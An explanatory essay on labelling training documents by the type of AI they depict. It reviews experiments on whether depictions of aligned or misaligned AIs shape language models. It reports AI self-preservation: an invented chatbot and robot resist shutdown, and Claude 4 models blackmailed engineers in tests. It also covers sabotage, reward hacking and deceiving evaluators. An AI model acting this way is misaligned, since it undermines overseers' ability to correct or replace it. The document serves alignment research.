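# Tagging which kind of AI a training document depicts

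## What an AI-type tag records and why anyone would want one

An AI-type tag is a label on a document that developers use to train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. It records which kind of AI the document depicts, such as a robot, a superintelligence or a chatbot. A separate behaviour label records whether that AI behaves well or badly. The tag could be useful because a model may learn more about itself from some of these depictions than from others, though this conjecture has only been partly tested.

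Take two invented documents. The first is from a short story:

> The foreman reached for the red switch. "I'd rather you didn't," said the welding robot, and laid its arm across the panel. It had trained every apprentice on the floor and had never raised its voice to any of them. "Let me show you the fault on line four. Then we can talk about me," it said, keeping its arm where it was.

The second is from a trade newsletter:

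> Staff told Tilda, the company's chat assistant, that a newer model would replace it at midnight. Tilda called them idiots. It stopped helping customers and announced in every open conversation that it was staying, until an engineer cut off its access.

In both documents, an AI refuses to let people switch it off. Suppose a developer trains a language model on them and releases it as a chat assistant. Should the model learn the same amount about itself from each?

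Tilda and the robot each resemble the chat assistant that the model is about to become, but in different ways. Tilda is a chat assistant, so most people would probably guess that Tilda counts for more. That guess is one form of the resemblance hypothesis, the claim that depictions similar to a model's own situation influence its self-concept and behaviour more than dissimilar ones. (Self-concept here means only what a model says or implies about what it is, without assuming that it experiences anything.) The robot behaves more like a chat assistant usually does, because it is patient and helpful until it refuses, and Tilda isn't. Which likeness matters depends on how a language model comes to have a character.

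### Where a language model gets its character

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in books, web pages, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants, as well as get the grammar right. The paper, written by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses "persona" for any character that a model learns to simulate in this way, whether a real person, a fictional one or a machine.

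A base model is one that has been through pretraining but not the later dialogue training. It will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Many developers follow pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on a smaller and more carefully selected mixture of text. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, Tice, Radmard and colleagues built models from scratch to test whether text about AI changes how models behave. They used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining, then 50 billion for midtraining.

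The last stage is post-training, which uses dialogue between a user and a character called the Assistant. The developer adjusts the model until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and harmless enough. The Assistant is not quite the same thing as the model. A base model can already play a rough version of it if someone puts a few sample conversations before the request. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training mostly refines a character the model could already produce, though they are openly unsure how complete this account is.

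The Assistant may draw on characters in the pretraining text, some of them odd. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. In another example, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning and stopped just before the point where it would name a secret goal. The model filled in the goal as making paperclips. That is the stock motive of the runaway AI in writing about AI takeover, and nothing in Claude's post-training would plausibly have rewarded it. Because the prompt was leading, the example is better evidence of which AI characters the model had learned than of what it would do unprompted.

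It is hard to say how much of this ancestry is machine and how much is human, but simple word counts show a difference between pretraining and post-training text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) reports searches of the Pile and Dolma, two large public collections of pretraining text. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens, but it is very common in post-training data. Phrases that report a machine's speech, such as "the chatbot said", occur 138 times in the Pile and 1,415 times in Dolma. These searches are crude because they use only a few fixed phrases, and the Pile predates ChatGPT. The distinction drawn from the counts is still useful. Pretraining text contains depictions of machines that speak, which are what AI-type tags are meant to label, whereas in post-training text the machine itself is speaking.

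### Acting on text that is not in the prompt

It isn't obvious that a depiction should affect a model's behaviour, because neither the robot nor Tilda will appear in the prompt when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet.

The link is out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines it as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of the steps appear in the text in front of the model. For example, if a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and must answer immediately, it may reply "Camilo José Cela". It has then presumably combined two facts from training (Swift was born in 1989, Cela won in 1989) without writing either down.

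A model can also combine facts about itself in the same way. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model responded in German. According to *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, a news article in Transformer, when the training also included the statement that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin, telling the model that it was Latent's AI was enough to make it respond in German.

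If text about an AI that responds in German can lead a model to do the same, text about AIs that resist shutdown might too. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made this worry widely known in March 2025, posting as TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. Misalignment means an AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Self-fulfilling misalignment is when a model behaves badly because its training text led it to expect that AIs behave badly. Turner called for researchers to build a dataset that measures the effect in existing models, then compare remedies at small scale, and only then have a large laboratory apply them. The essay also warns that the place to intervene is AI training, and that people worried about AI should keep voicing their concerns. Turner has called the idea "pretty hypothetical", but Tice and colleagues have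 since found that adding training text about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs can shift a model's behaviour in the matching direction.

Some critics doubt that it matters in the long run. Raemon, a commenter under the essay, expected a sufficiently capable AI to rediscover deception even if its early training data contained no examples of it. Turner replied that this misunderstands the claim, which is that training on statements that AIs deceive strengthens whatever inside the model produces deception. Turner accepted that a model may well find out that deception exists anyway. The two were partly discussing different things, since Raemon meant systems well beyond human ability and Turner meant the tendencies that training leaves in a model.

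A different objection comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It points out that there are already thousands of stories about good AIs, thousands about bad ones, and millions about good and bad people, so one more can hardly have much effect. That reasoning works if every story has the same influence. Under the resemblance hypothesis, some stories have more influence than others, so the number that matter could be far smaller than the total. Estimating how much smaller requires knowing which kind of AI each document depicts.

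The kinds of AI also seem to differ in how well they behave in the text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) includes the argument that the chatbots in pretraining text are overwhelmingly aligned, and that experts mostly discuss their weakness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), whereas discussion of superintelligence is far less favourable. If so, the same corpus would give a model a decent reputation if it saw itself as a chatbot and a terrible one if it saw itself as a superintelligence. A count of good and bad AIs that ignored type would average the two and hide this difference.

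### Four ways to resemble a model

The resemblance hypothesis changes a good deal depending on what "similar to the model" means. A character might match the model in at least four ways: in kind, in conduct and role, in name, or in situation. These often occur together in real documents, but not always, and each would need a different set of labels.

Most people have likeness in kind in mind, meaning that the model takes after AIs, or more exactly language models, because it is one. Tilda should then influence the model more than the robot does, unless the model sorts kinds too coarsely to separate them, which there is some reason to suspect. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which presents work first published in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, now an old model, describes internal features, patterns of activity that researchers can tie to a concept. One feature for robots and other machines referred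 to as "he" or "she", and another for statements that machines lack consciousness or feelings, are among those active when the Assistant is about to speak. On this evidence, the model's picture of its own Assistant draws on common tropes about AI in general. It remains unclear what the model does with such features.

Developers can also try to remove the likeness between a model and the AIs depicted in its training data. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, states that Claude is not the robotic AI of science fiction, a digital human or a simple chat assistant. If a model fully absorbed that, no existing depiction would match it in kind. Under the kind version, a tagging scheme needs a set of categories for artificial minds, as the name "AI-type tag" suggests. The categories should be fine-grained, because an analyst can merge robots with chatbots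 later but cannot separate them if they share a tag.

Comparing conduct and role leads to the opposite conclusion about the two documents. If a model takes after characters who act as it does and do the same job, the courteous robot who trains apprentices is the closer match, and its refusal is the one to worry about. Experiments in *Story Imprinting* (2026) directly support this version. Assistants trained on stories about humans picked up habits more readily from helpful, polite characters than from dismissive ones. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs had no significantly greater effect than stories about people, which fits poorly with the idea that a model takes after characters of its own kind.

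This is also awkward for AI-type tagging. If the conduct version is right, the tag records the wrong attribute and covers too few documents, since the human doctors, librarians and advisers in the corpus would matter as well. Adding a behaviour label would not be enough by itself. An annotator marking how the AI acts would label both the robot and Tilda "misaligned" and miss the difference between them, which is their manner beforehand.

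The narrowest form of likeness is a shared name. On this version, documents about Tilda matter a great deal to a model sold as Tilda and hardly at all to any other. Pangolin demonstrates this cleanly, because only a name, or the name of a maker, tied the model to the statements about it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) hints at something similar in a commercial system. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios that gave an AI the chance to sabotage cancer research, and varied what the AI was called. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the name was not Claude, though still quite often when it was. This suggests that Claude's safety training is partly tied to the word "Claude". But the name varied only in the test, not in the training text, so the result does not establish that documents about Claude shape the model more than documents about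 Tilda.

Names are at least easy to record. An annotator copies down what the document calls the AI and who made it, and a developer can search the list later. Searching later is useful because much pretraining text is older than the product name of the model trained on it, and the developer may choose that name last.

Situation means the predicament the AI is in, such as a test, a public release or replacement by a newer version. The robot and Tilda rate about the same here, since both face a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why earlier Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to the behavior that pretraining had made likely for an AI in such a story.

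A human character can also share an AI's predicament. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate which training documents most influenced a given output, to study an answer in which an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. The top-ranked document was about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The second was about a man dying of thirst in the desert, too weak to crawl away from a snake. Bronson Schoen, commenting on Turner's essay, raised the second passage as a difficulty, since removing HAL from the corpus would leave that passage in. This is a single answer and the method only estimates influence, but HAL resembles the assistant in both kind and situation, while the man, who ranked second, resembles it only in situation. A tagging scheme based on shared predicament would need a field for what is happening to the character,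 and would again have to include characters who are not AIs.

Real cases seldom separate the versions so neatly. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that an early version of the model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, down to the name of a fictional chicken company in the scenario. The AI in those transcripts was a language model, was called Claude, and believed it was in training. Because three of the four likenesses were present at once, we can't tell from the incident which of them led the model to adopt the persona. This is a good reason to record kind, manner, name and situation separately rather than combine them into one judgment of how much a document resembles the model.

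Nobody appears to have released a training corpus tagged by type of AI, though a dataset-sharing site or a film scholar's catalogue of robots might hold something close. The closest work in the research literature is a two-stage blocklist that Tice and colleagues ran over their training text to catch general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human entities such as HAL. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, all of which they removed and replaced by repeating other documents. That is a lot of text to remove if only the part about language-model assistants has any effect, and a developer can't use a list of blocked terms to separate that part from the text about robots.

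## Experiments that train models on documents about AI

Tagging a corpus by type of AI is worth doing only if depictions of AI change the models trained on them. Tice and colleagues, a group at OpenAI and a group at Anthropic have each trained models on such depictions and measured the effect. None set out to compare kinds of AI, so readers have to infer from sample documents and prompts which kinds each team depicted.

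### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the most controlled of these experiments. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is small by current standards. The models had the same design and differed only in their training text about AI. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on similar text without most of the discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

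To test the models, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question starts with a line identifying the model as an AI and offers one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, inspired by *AI 2027*, the model is in charge of designing its own successor. It can either give the successor the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators.

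For each of the 2,671 questions that came from articles, essays and podcasts, the researchers also generated thousands of training documents showing an AI in a similar situation. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. These held-out questions test whether the effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option as a base model and after post-training. The post-trained models were tested with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

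| Text about AI in training | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, matched questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned depictions added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned depictions added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Adding aligned depictions had by far the largest effect. The effect was just as strong on the held-out questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers. But the held-out questions are fairly similar to the others, because one model wrote both sets in the same two-option format and about the same worries, such as deception, power-seeking and avoiding shutdown.

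The effect of removing text about AI is harder to interpret. The ordinary model's score of 45% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it barely distinguished between the two options. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position. The researchers averaged over both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. Some of the drop from 45% to 31% may therefore reflect better handling of multiple-choice questions rather than more positive associations with AI. And because the blocklist removed text about all kinds of AI, nobody can tell which kind mattered.

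Misaligned depictions raised the rate of choosing the misaligned option by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Each condition had only one training run, so the six-point difference might not replicate. Late exposure raised the rate much more. A model that got the misaligned documents only in midtraining chose the misaligned option on 67% of the matched questions and 60% of the held-out ones. For a model that got them in a short extra stage at the very end of training, the figures were 74% and 68%.

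Post-training narrowed the gaps between the models but did not close them. All four models were trained on the same 2.15 million sample conversations, and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The model with aligned depictions was 36 points better than the ordinary one before post-training and 25 points better after it. Surprisingly, the model that had seen misaligned depictions throughout also finished ahead of the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But the two models that got such documents late remained worse than the ordinary one, at 42% and 43% against 34%. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing reverses the result.

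Most of the documents don't seem to specify a kind of AI. The researchers' prompt asked for a document about "an AI" in a given situation and didn't specify its body, product name or capabilities. In the published samples, "a highly capable AI" designs its successor, a system called the Monitor checks another AI's code for a data centre, and an unnamed system at an invented company decides how much effort to put into making its reasoning legible. None of these is a robot or a chatbot like Tilda. The test questions address the model as "an artificial intelligence", the same broad category. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that depictions of AI can change how a model answers when addressed as an AI, but it doesn't show whether documents about robots would have worked as well.

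### Kindly companions and angels

In an appendix to the same paper, Tice and colleagues come closer to comparing depictions of different kinds of AI. They tried two other text mixtures during midtraining, both made with Hyperstition, a project that generates stories about good AIs in the hope that models will behave like them.

The first mixture consisted of 5,219 long works of fiction. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, Aaron Silverbook describes them as retellings of out-of-copyright plots, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a supportive AI companion who does not turn evil. The second consisted of 28,872 shorter stories about a being named only by a newly invented symbol, which the paper calls a special token. According to *Special Persona Training*, Hyperstition's account of the project, these beings are closer to angels than to AIs. They appear in ancient Egypt, Song Dynasty China and the Great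 Depression as advisers, village elders or members of a household, and they are always good to people. The plan was to train a model on these stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings, so as to avoid the bad reputation of AI.

Neither mixture worked nearly as well as the scenario documents. But the model trained on the special-token stories chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model when told in a prompt that it was a special token. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that a character other than an AI assistant can acquire good tendencies from training text. The comparison overstates the stories' effect, though, because the researchers had added them to text from which they had already filtered most discussion of AI, and filtering alone had lowered the rate from 45% to 31%.

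A companion on Huckleberry Finn's raft and an angel in ancient Egypt are both less like a language model than "a highly capable AI" is, and both had less effect. Too much else changed at the same time to attribute the difference to type.

The datasets differ in how much of the text concerns the character's conduct. Scenario documents average about 740 tokens (total tokens divided by number of documents), nearly all of them about one decision by one AI. The special-token stories average about 12,000 tokens, and the retold novels about 169,000. Most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other people, and the good character is often not the protagonist. In an online discussion of a draft of their paper in December 2025, Tice and colleagues estimated that the special-token stories contained perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the character should behave. The retold novels supplied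 more tokens than the scenario documents did in midtraining (881 million against about 500 million), so volume can't explain why the novels did worse.

The scenario documents also had an advantage on the test, because the researchers had written them to match its questions. Fabien, a commenter on the draft, was surprised that the fiction had not worked better, and guessed that much of the main effect came from this match. The researchers accept in the final paper that it may be the primary reason. A model that has seen hundreds of documents about AIs declining to deceive their evaluators is well prepared for a question about deceiving evaluators, a situation that seldom comes up in stories about characters like Huckleberry Finn's companion.

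Genre also changed, but only partly. The scenario documents included science fiction passages and film plot summaries alongside research papers and news articles. The other mixtures added full-length fiction, in which the good behaviour appears only occasionally.

Tice and colleagues propose a fairer comparison, in which special-token documents would come from the same source as the scenario documents. This would keep the situation, length and genre the same and change only who is acting. Hyperstition's *Special Persona Training* ends up more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give a model a character, and suggests trying something as simple and repetitive as *CoComelon*, the cartoon for toddlers.

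### The same documents in a stronger model

If closeness to the test explains much of the effect, the effect should fade as the tests become less like the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found roughly this. The team took a model with standard pretraining, about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy skipped this step.

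All three copies then went through further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Here the copies earned rewards for answers that a program could check. The team deliberately left out safety training, which might have hidden or amplified the documents' effect.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy trained with aligned documents did best of the three and the copy trained with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies scored much better than the earlier models.

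The team then gave the models seven tests in a chat format. One used real, anonymized ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out deception. Others measured willingness to blackmail someone or remove safety checks. On five of the seven tests, it made little difference whether the training documents showed aligned or misaligned AIs. The model trained on documents about aligned AIs did better on blackmail, but the one trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

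In the last set of tests, the three copies of the model worked as agents, taking actions and not just answering. Some tasks gave them a chance to break rules in secret, and others were coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Their average scores did not differ significantly.

The most puzzling result came from the chat tests, where both copies with extra documents did at least as well on every test as the copy without them. Documents about bad AIs seem to have helped about as much as documents about good ones. OpenAI's tentative explanation is that both kinds made alignment more salient to the model, so it learned good behaviour faster in later training. If that is right, a behaviour label could be misleading, because a document about a misaligned AI would not always push the model towards misalignment.

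The AIs in the sample documents are of much the same kind as before. In one plot summary, an AI monitor called Astra has to decide whether to be open about what it finds in another AI's code, and in a news article, a monitor keeps quiet about a security flaw. The effect went from clear to undetectable even though every test used the same model and the same kind of AI in the documents. Similarity between the model and the depicted AI was therefore not enough for the lesson to transfer from one setting to another. The format and the situation changed between the tests, so the results fit better with the idea that a model draws on characters in a similar predicament.

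The team did not dismiss the general approach. They had tried only one family of documents, and thought that 340 million tokens might be too few or that the effect might last better if the documents were inserted earlier. They also said such training might make models better at recognising tests, in which case a better score would not mean better behaviour.

### Anthropic's constitution and stories

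Anthropic's results were more encouraging, partly because it used different documents and different later training. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in tests. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have generalised from some other part of training. Safety training might also have left a gap, which the model filled with what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave.

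Kutasov and colleagues favoured the third explanation partly because sabotage was more common when the AI was not called Claude. The kind of AI had not changed, but they think an unfamiliar name detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped, so it fell back on its general expectations about AI.

To try to change those general expectations, they then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, followed by a generic set of sample conversations. This model misbehaved significantly less than one given only the conversations when both were tested in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to do wrong. The stories were not about blackmail or the other crimes in the tests.

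These stories came from a prompt for fiction "describing superintelligent AI". Claude Sonnet 4 was not superintelligent, and in the blackmail test it played an office agent reading company email. So stories about a rather different kind of AI still affected it. Stories about chat assistants might have worked better or worse, but Anthropic did not report a matched set of them.

A later batch of about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, was closer to a chat assistant's usual work. Many described ordinary but difficult conversations with users. The narration focused on the AI's reasons and inner state, and showed it setting boundaries or staying calm under criticism. Adding this batch to the earlier training documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the attention to psychological health mattered, but say that any stories about kind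 and ethical AIs might have been enough.

For the largest part of the training text, Anthropic generated imitation blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other nonfiction documents that discuss the constitution. It tried documents about Claude by name and documents about AIs in general. Training on a collection of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. With a greater emphasis on positive stories, the rate fell from 65% to 19%.

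Anthropic's stories differed considerably from those in Tice and colleagues' appendix, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Anthropic's stories centred on the AI's decisions and its reasons for them, while Hyperstition's AI companion was one of many characters in *Huckleberry Finn*. Anthropic also used a much more capable model, which may be better at applying a lesson from a gentle story to a test about blackmail. Together, the results suggest that fiction can work, and that it matters a good deal how much of it concerns the AI's conduct.

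Even after all this training, the model answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what it thinks itself. Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model. A model can evidently learn a lot about a character without fully taking that character to be itself.

### Why the two laboratories got different results

OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents differed more in content than in quantity. Each OpenAI document described one choice by an AI with no connection to the model being trained. Anthropic's documents explained a whole set of values, often gave the reasons behind them, and in many cases attached them to the name Claude. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens per run, and Anthropic's larger collection was a similar size, though Anthropic saw some effect with only 14 million.

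The later training also differed. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the benefit lasted by putting a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. It did, and the model kept improving, but this training pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct mathematics and working code, which did nothing to reinforce the documents' lesson, so its experiment is a harder test of whether documents have a lasting effect by themselves. Neither set-up reproduces the full training of a commercial model, which mixes both kinds of reward.

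OpenAI also trained a model on misaligned depictions, a control that Anthropic lacked. Anthropic compared its story-trained model with one trained on no extra documents, so its result doesn't show how much of the fall in blackmail came from the good example and how much from training on any text about AI ethics. On its own blackmail test, at least, OpenAI got results that broadly agree with Anthropic's. They suggest that both may contribute, since the two copies trained on extra documents did better than the copy without them, and the copy trained on aligned documents did best.

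### Does post-training outweigh all of this?

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values, and that post-training matters much more. This is a broader objection than the one that a single story is a tiny share of the training data. Written when Claude 4 was current, the essay points to Claude, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. Claude even seems to share the company's interest in animal welfare, which is not typical of internet text or fictional robots. When it does go wrong, for instance by flattering people, the cause is usually something post-training rewarded.

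The group expected this to become more true as companies spent a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. It also discussed a 2025 Anthropic experiment by Hu and colleagues, who trained a model on invented documents about Claude's habit of reward hacking (gaming the score on a task instead of doing the task). The model started to hack more, but most of the effect vanished after any post-training that addressed its behaviour. The invented documents were also far more prominent than stories scattered through a pretraining corpus would be.

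A good deal of later evidence supports this view. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning affected results on chat and agentic tests more than the documents did. Tice and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. All four of their models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, and the depictions of aligned AI gave no consistent protection.

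*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model ten times larger. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped a model with this belief could learn to hack without becoming worse in other ways, but this did not work.

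Even Anthropic's own figures show that a little post-training can have a large effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the Assistant gives careful advice. Misbehaviour in the honeypots fell from 22% to about 1%. No collection of stories reduced misbehaviour nearly as much relative to its size.

Claude 4 is an awkward example for the AI Futures Project to choose, since it is the model family that resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of its safety training at the time was chat without tools, and the blackmail appeared when the model was acting as an agent with access to email. Claude's good behavior in conversation is therefore little evidence of what it will do in situations that post-training didn't cover. A commenter under the essay similarly argued that a model falls back on characters from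 pretraining once it is far enough from anything post-training covered.

The evidence that the model falls back on *AI* characters in particular is weaker. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't prove bad stories had caused it. The model could equally have learned blackmail from fiction about people. Most of these experiments also used concentrated, purpose-made text, so the objection that the invented documents were unusually prominent still partly applies. The main evidence about text that people actually wrote is Tice and colleagues' comparison between ordinary and filtered data, where the gap after post-training was only six points on the matched questions and eight on the held-out ones.

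A newer experiment gives more reason to think that pretraining has lasting effects. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) had a model insert short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents, judging the preceding text against a written constitution. Each comment followed the same assistant marker that later preceded the Assistant's replies in post-training. The comments are therefore more like early examples of the Assistant speaking than depictions of some AI, so there is little need to ask which kind of AI they resemble.

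One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on these comments from the start of pretraining, and another only in midtraining. Both then went through identical post-training. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the first model chose risky actions less often, while the second did no better than a model that had never seen the comments. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair of models and 19 points in the larger pair. This is some evidence against the idea that post-training erases the effects of earlier training, although post-training here consisted only of training on sample conversations, with no reinforcement learning.

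This result also differs from Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. The two teams used different text and different tests, so both may be right. Minder and colleagues did find that late comments were enough to make a model resist jailbreaks. They also found that the benefits shrank when the replies in post-training did not match the character from pretraining. On this account, post-training remains important, partly because it determines which of the characters learned in pretraining becomes the Assistant.

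The AI Futures Project also concedes, in a footnote to its essay, that if *AI 2027* turned out to be uncannily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in that scenario rather than with R2-D2 or the Terminator. Another footnote reports that one expert worried less about text on AIs in general than about documents describing a specific model, which a later model might take to be itself.

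## Which characters a model takes after

None of these experiments tests which character a model takes after when its training text contains more than one sort. A better test is to put two sorts of character in the same training text, give each sort its own habit, and check which habit the model picks up. *Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 paper by a team from the research group Truthful AI, reports such a test. It provides the most direct evidence so far on the resemblance hypothesis, although almost all of its characters are human.

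### Bees and crows

The team started with two types of character who give advice. In 4,000 short stories, the person asked for advice is helpful and polite, and in another 4,000 they are dismissive and unhelpful.

In half the stories of each type, the person seeking advice tells the character not to do something, such as edit a draft. Helpful characters react to this trigger by talking about bees, and dismissive characters react by talking about crows. These arbitrary habits are tracers that later show which characters the model took after, because ordinary training is unlikely to make an assistant bring up bees when a user asks it not to edit something.

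The team then trained Kimi-K2.6, an open model that had already been post-trained, on all 8,000 stories together. In each training example, a user asked for a story and the Assistant wrote it, so the model was trained to write about these people rather than speak as one of them.

For the test, a second model played a user who wanted help with an ordinary task, such as planning a barbecue. After two normal exchanges, this user told the Assistant not to do something, and another model judged whether the reply digressed to bees or crows.

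Finally, the team repeated everything with the tracers swapped, so that the helpful characters talked about crows and the dismissive ones about bees. Without the swap, the team couldn't rule out that a model mentioned bees more often only because they are easier to work into a conversation.

Averaged over both arrangements, the Assistant picked up the helpful characters' tracer in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' tracer in about 10%. The team calls this the affinity effect: the more a character resembles the Assistant, the more readily the Assistant adopts its habits. The effect also appeared with a different trigger (rudeness) and different tracers (talking like a pirate or like Shakespeare). It also appeared, at lower rates, in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

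The Assistant also adopted the helpful characters' tracers more often than those of sarcastic advisers, saboteurs who gave subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone, and peers who both asked and answered questions. The gap was smallest with polite characters who sought help instead of giving it, where the Assistant adopted the helper's tracer about 30% of the time and the help-seeker's about 20%. Manner and role both seem to matter, but polite help-seekers passed on their tracer more often than dismissive helpers did. That last comparison calls for caution because the figures come from separate training runs.

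The models had learned both habits. When a system prompt made the same models dismissive, they switched to the dismissive characters' tracer. So a document about an unpleasant character may still be harmful even if the Assistant is normally pleasant, because its influence may stay hidden until a system prompt or a jailbreak pushes the model into a similar character.

The Assistant took on the characters' preferences as well as their habits. In other stories, the characters helped competently with spreadsheets and never said how they felt about it, but their body language suggested pleasure or distaste. The Assistant chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 66% of the time after training on the stories that suggested pleasure, and 16% of the time after training on those that suggested distaste. Both sets of stories would get the same behaviour label, since the characters did the same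 things.

### French sentences and university mugs

The models may have been matching more than conduct. In one experiment, the rival character was helpful but sarcastic, answered with numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The team used system prompts to give the Assistant these features one at a time. In general, the more features it shared with the rival, the more often it showed the rival's tracer. Even a polite Assistant favoured the sarcastic character's tracer when it used lists and ended in French, so superficial similarities can outweigh a difference in temperament.

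More strangely, GPT-4.1 took after characters linked to elite universities more often than characters linked to other universities. The team wrote stories about advisers with a blank for a university's name, on a mug or a sweatshirt, and filled it in last. Some advisers got Stanford or MIT, and others got Wichita State or Middle Tennessee State. GPT-4.1 adopted the tracer of the elite-university characters in 49.6% of conversations and that of the others in 21.7%.

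Moral views transferred in a similar way. When the characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, and the others argued for helping people alive today, the model gave future-focused answers to 54.8% of open questions. When the groups swapped positions, the figure was 21.1%.

Nobody had trained the Assistant to think of itself as a Stanford graduate. The team suggests that it may resemble Stanford graduates incidentally, because it is a technical expert on many subjects, or that representing it this way may have helped the model do well in post-training. An annotator would probably not have thought to record a character's university, so tags based on what looks important to a person may miss attributes that matter to a model.

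### People or machines

The team also ran preliminary experiments with stories about AIs instead of people. The most important result for AI-type tagging is that the habits of AI characters did not transfer to the Assistant significantly more than those of human characters.

The team detected no reliable advantage for AI characters over human ones, while a change of manner produced a fivefold difference. If likeness in kind were very important, changing the characters from people to AIs should have made a clear difference, because the Assistant is an AI and these models still identified as AIs after training. The results therefore favour matching by conduct over matching by kind, and they are the best reason in the literature to doubt that an AI-type tag would predict much.

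However, the finding takes up only a sentence or two, with no figures, sample sizes or description of the AIs in the stories. "Not significantly greater" could still mean a real but modest advantage that the tests were too small to detect. The team also didn't test one kind of AI against another in this comparison. If it makes little difference whether a character is a person or an AI, it probably also makes little difference whether the AI is a robot or a chatbot, but this is a guess.

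Another limitation is that bees and crows have nothing to do with being an AI. A polite librarian is as good a model as a polite chatbot for how to react when someone says "don't edit this". Human characters are much less useful as models for how to react to being copied, retrained or replaced by a newer version. Depictions of AIs might matter more in those situations, but nobody has published a tracer experiment that tests this.

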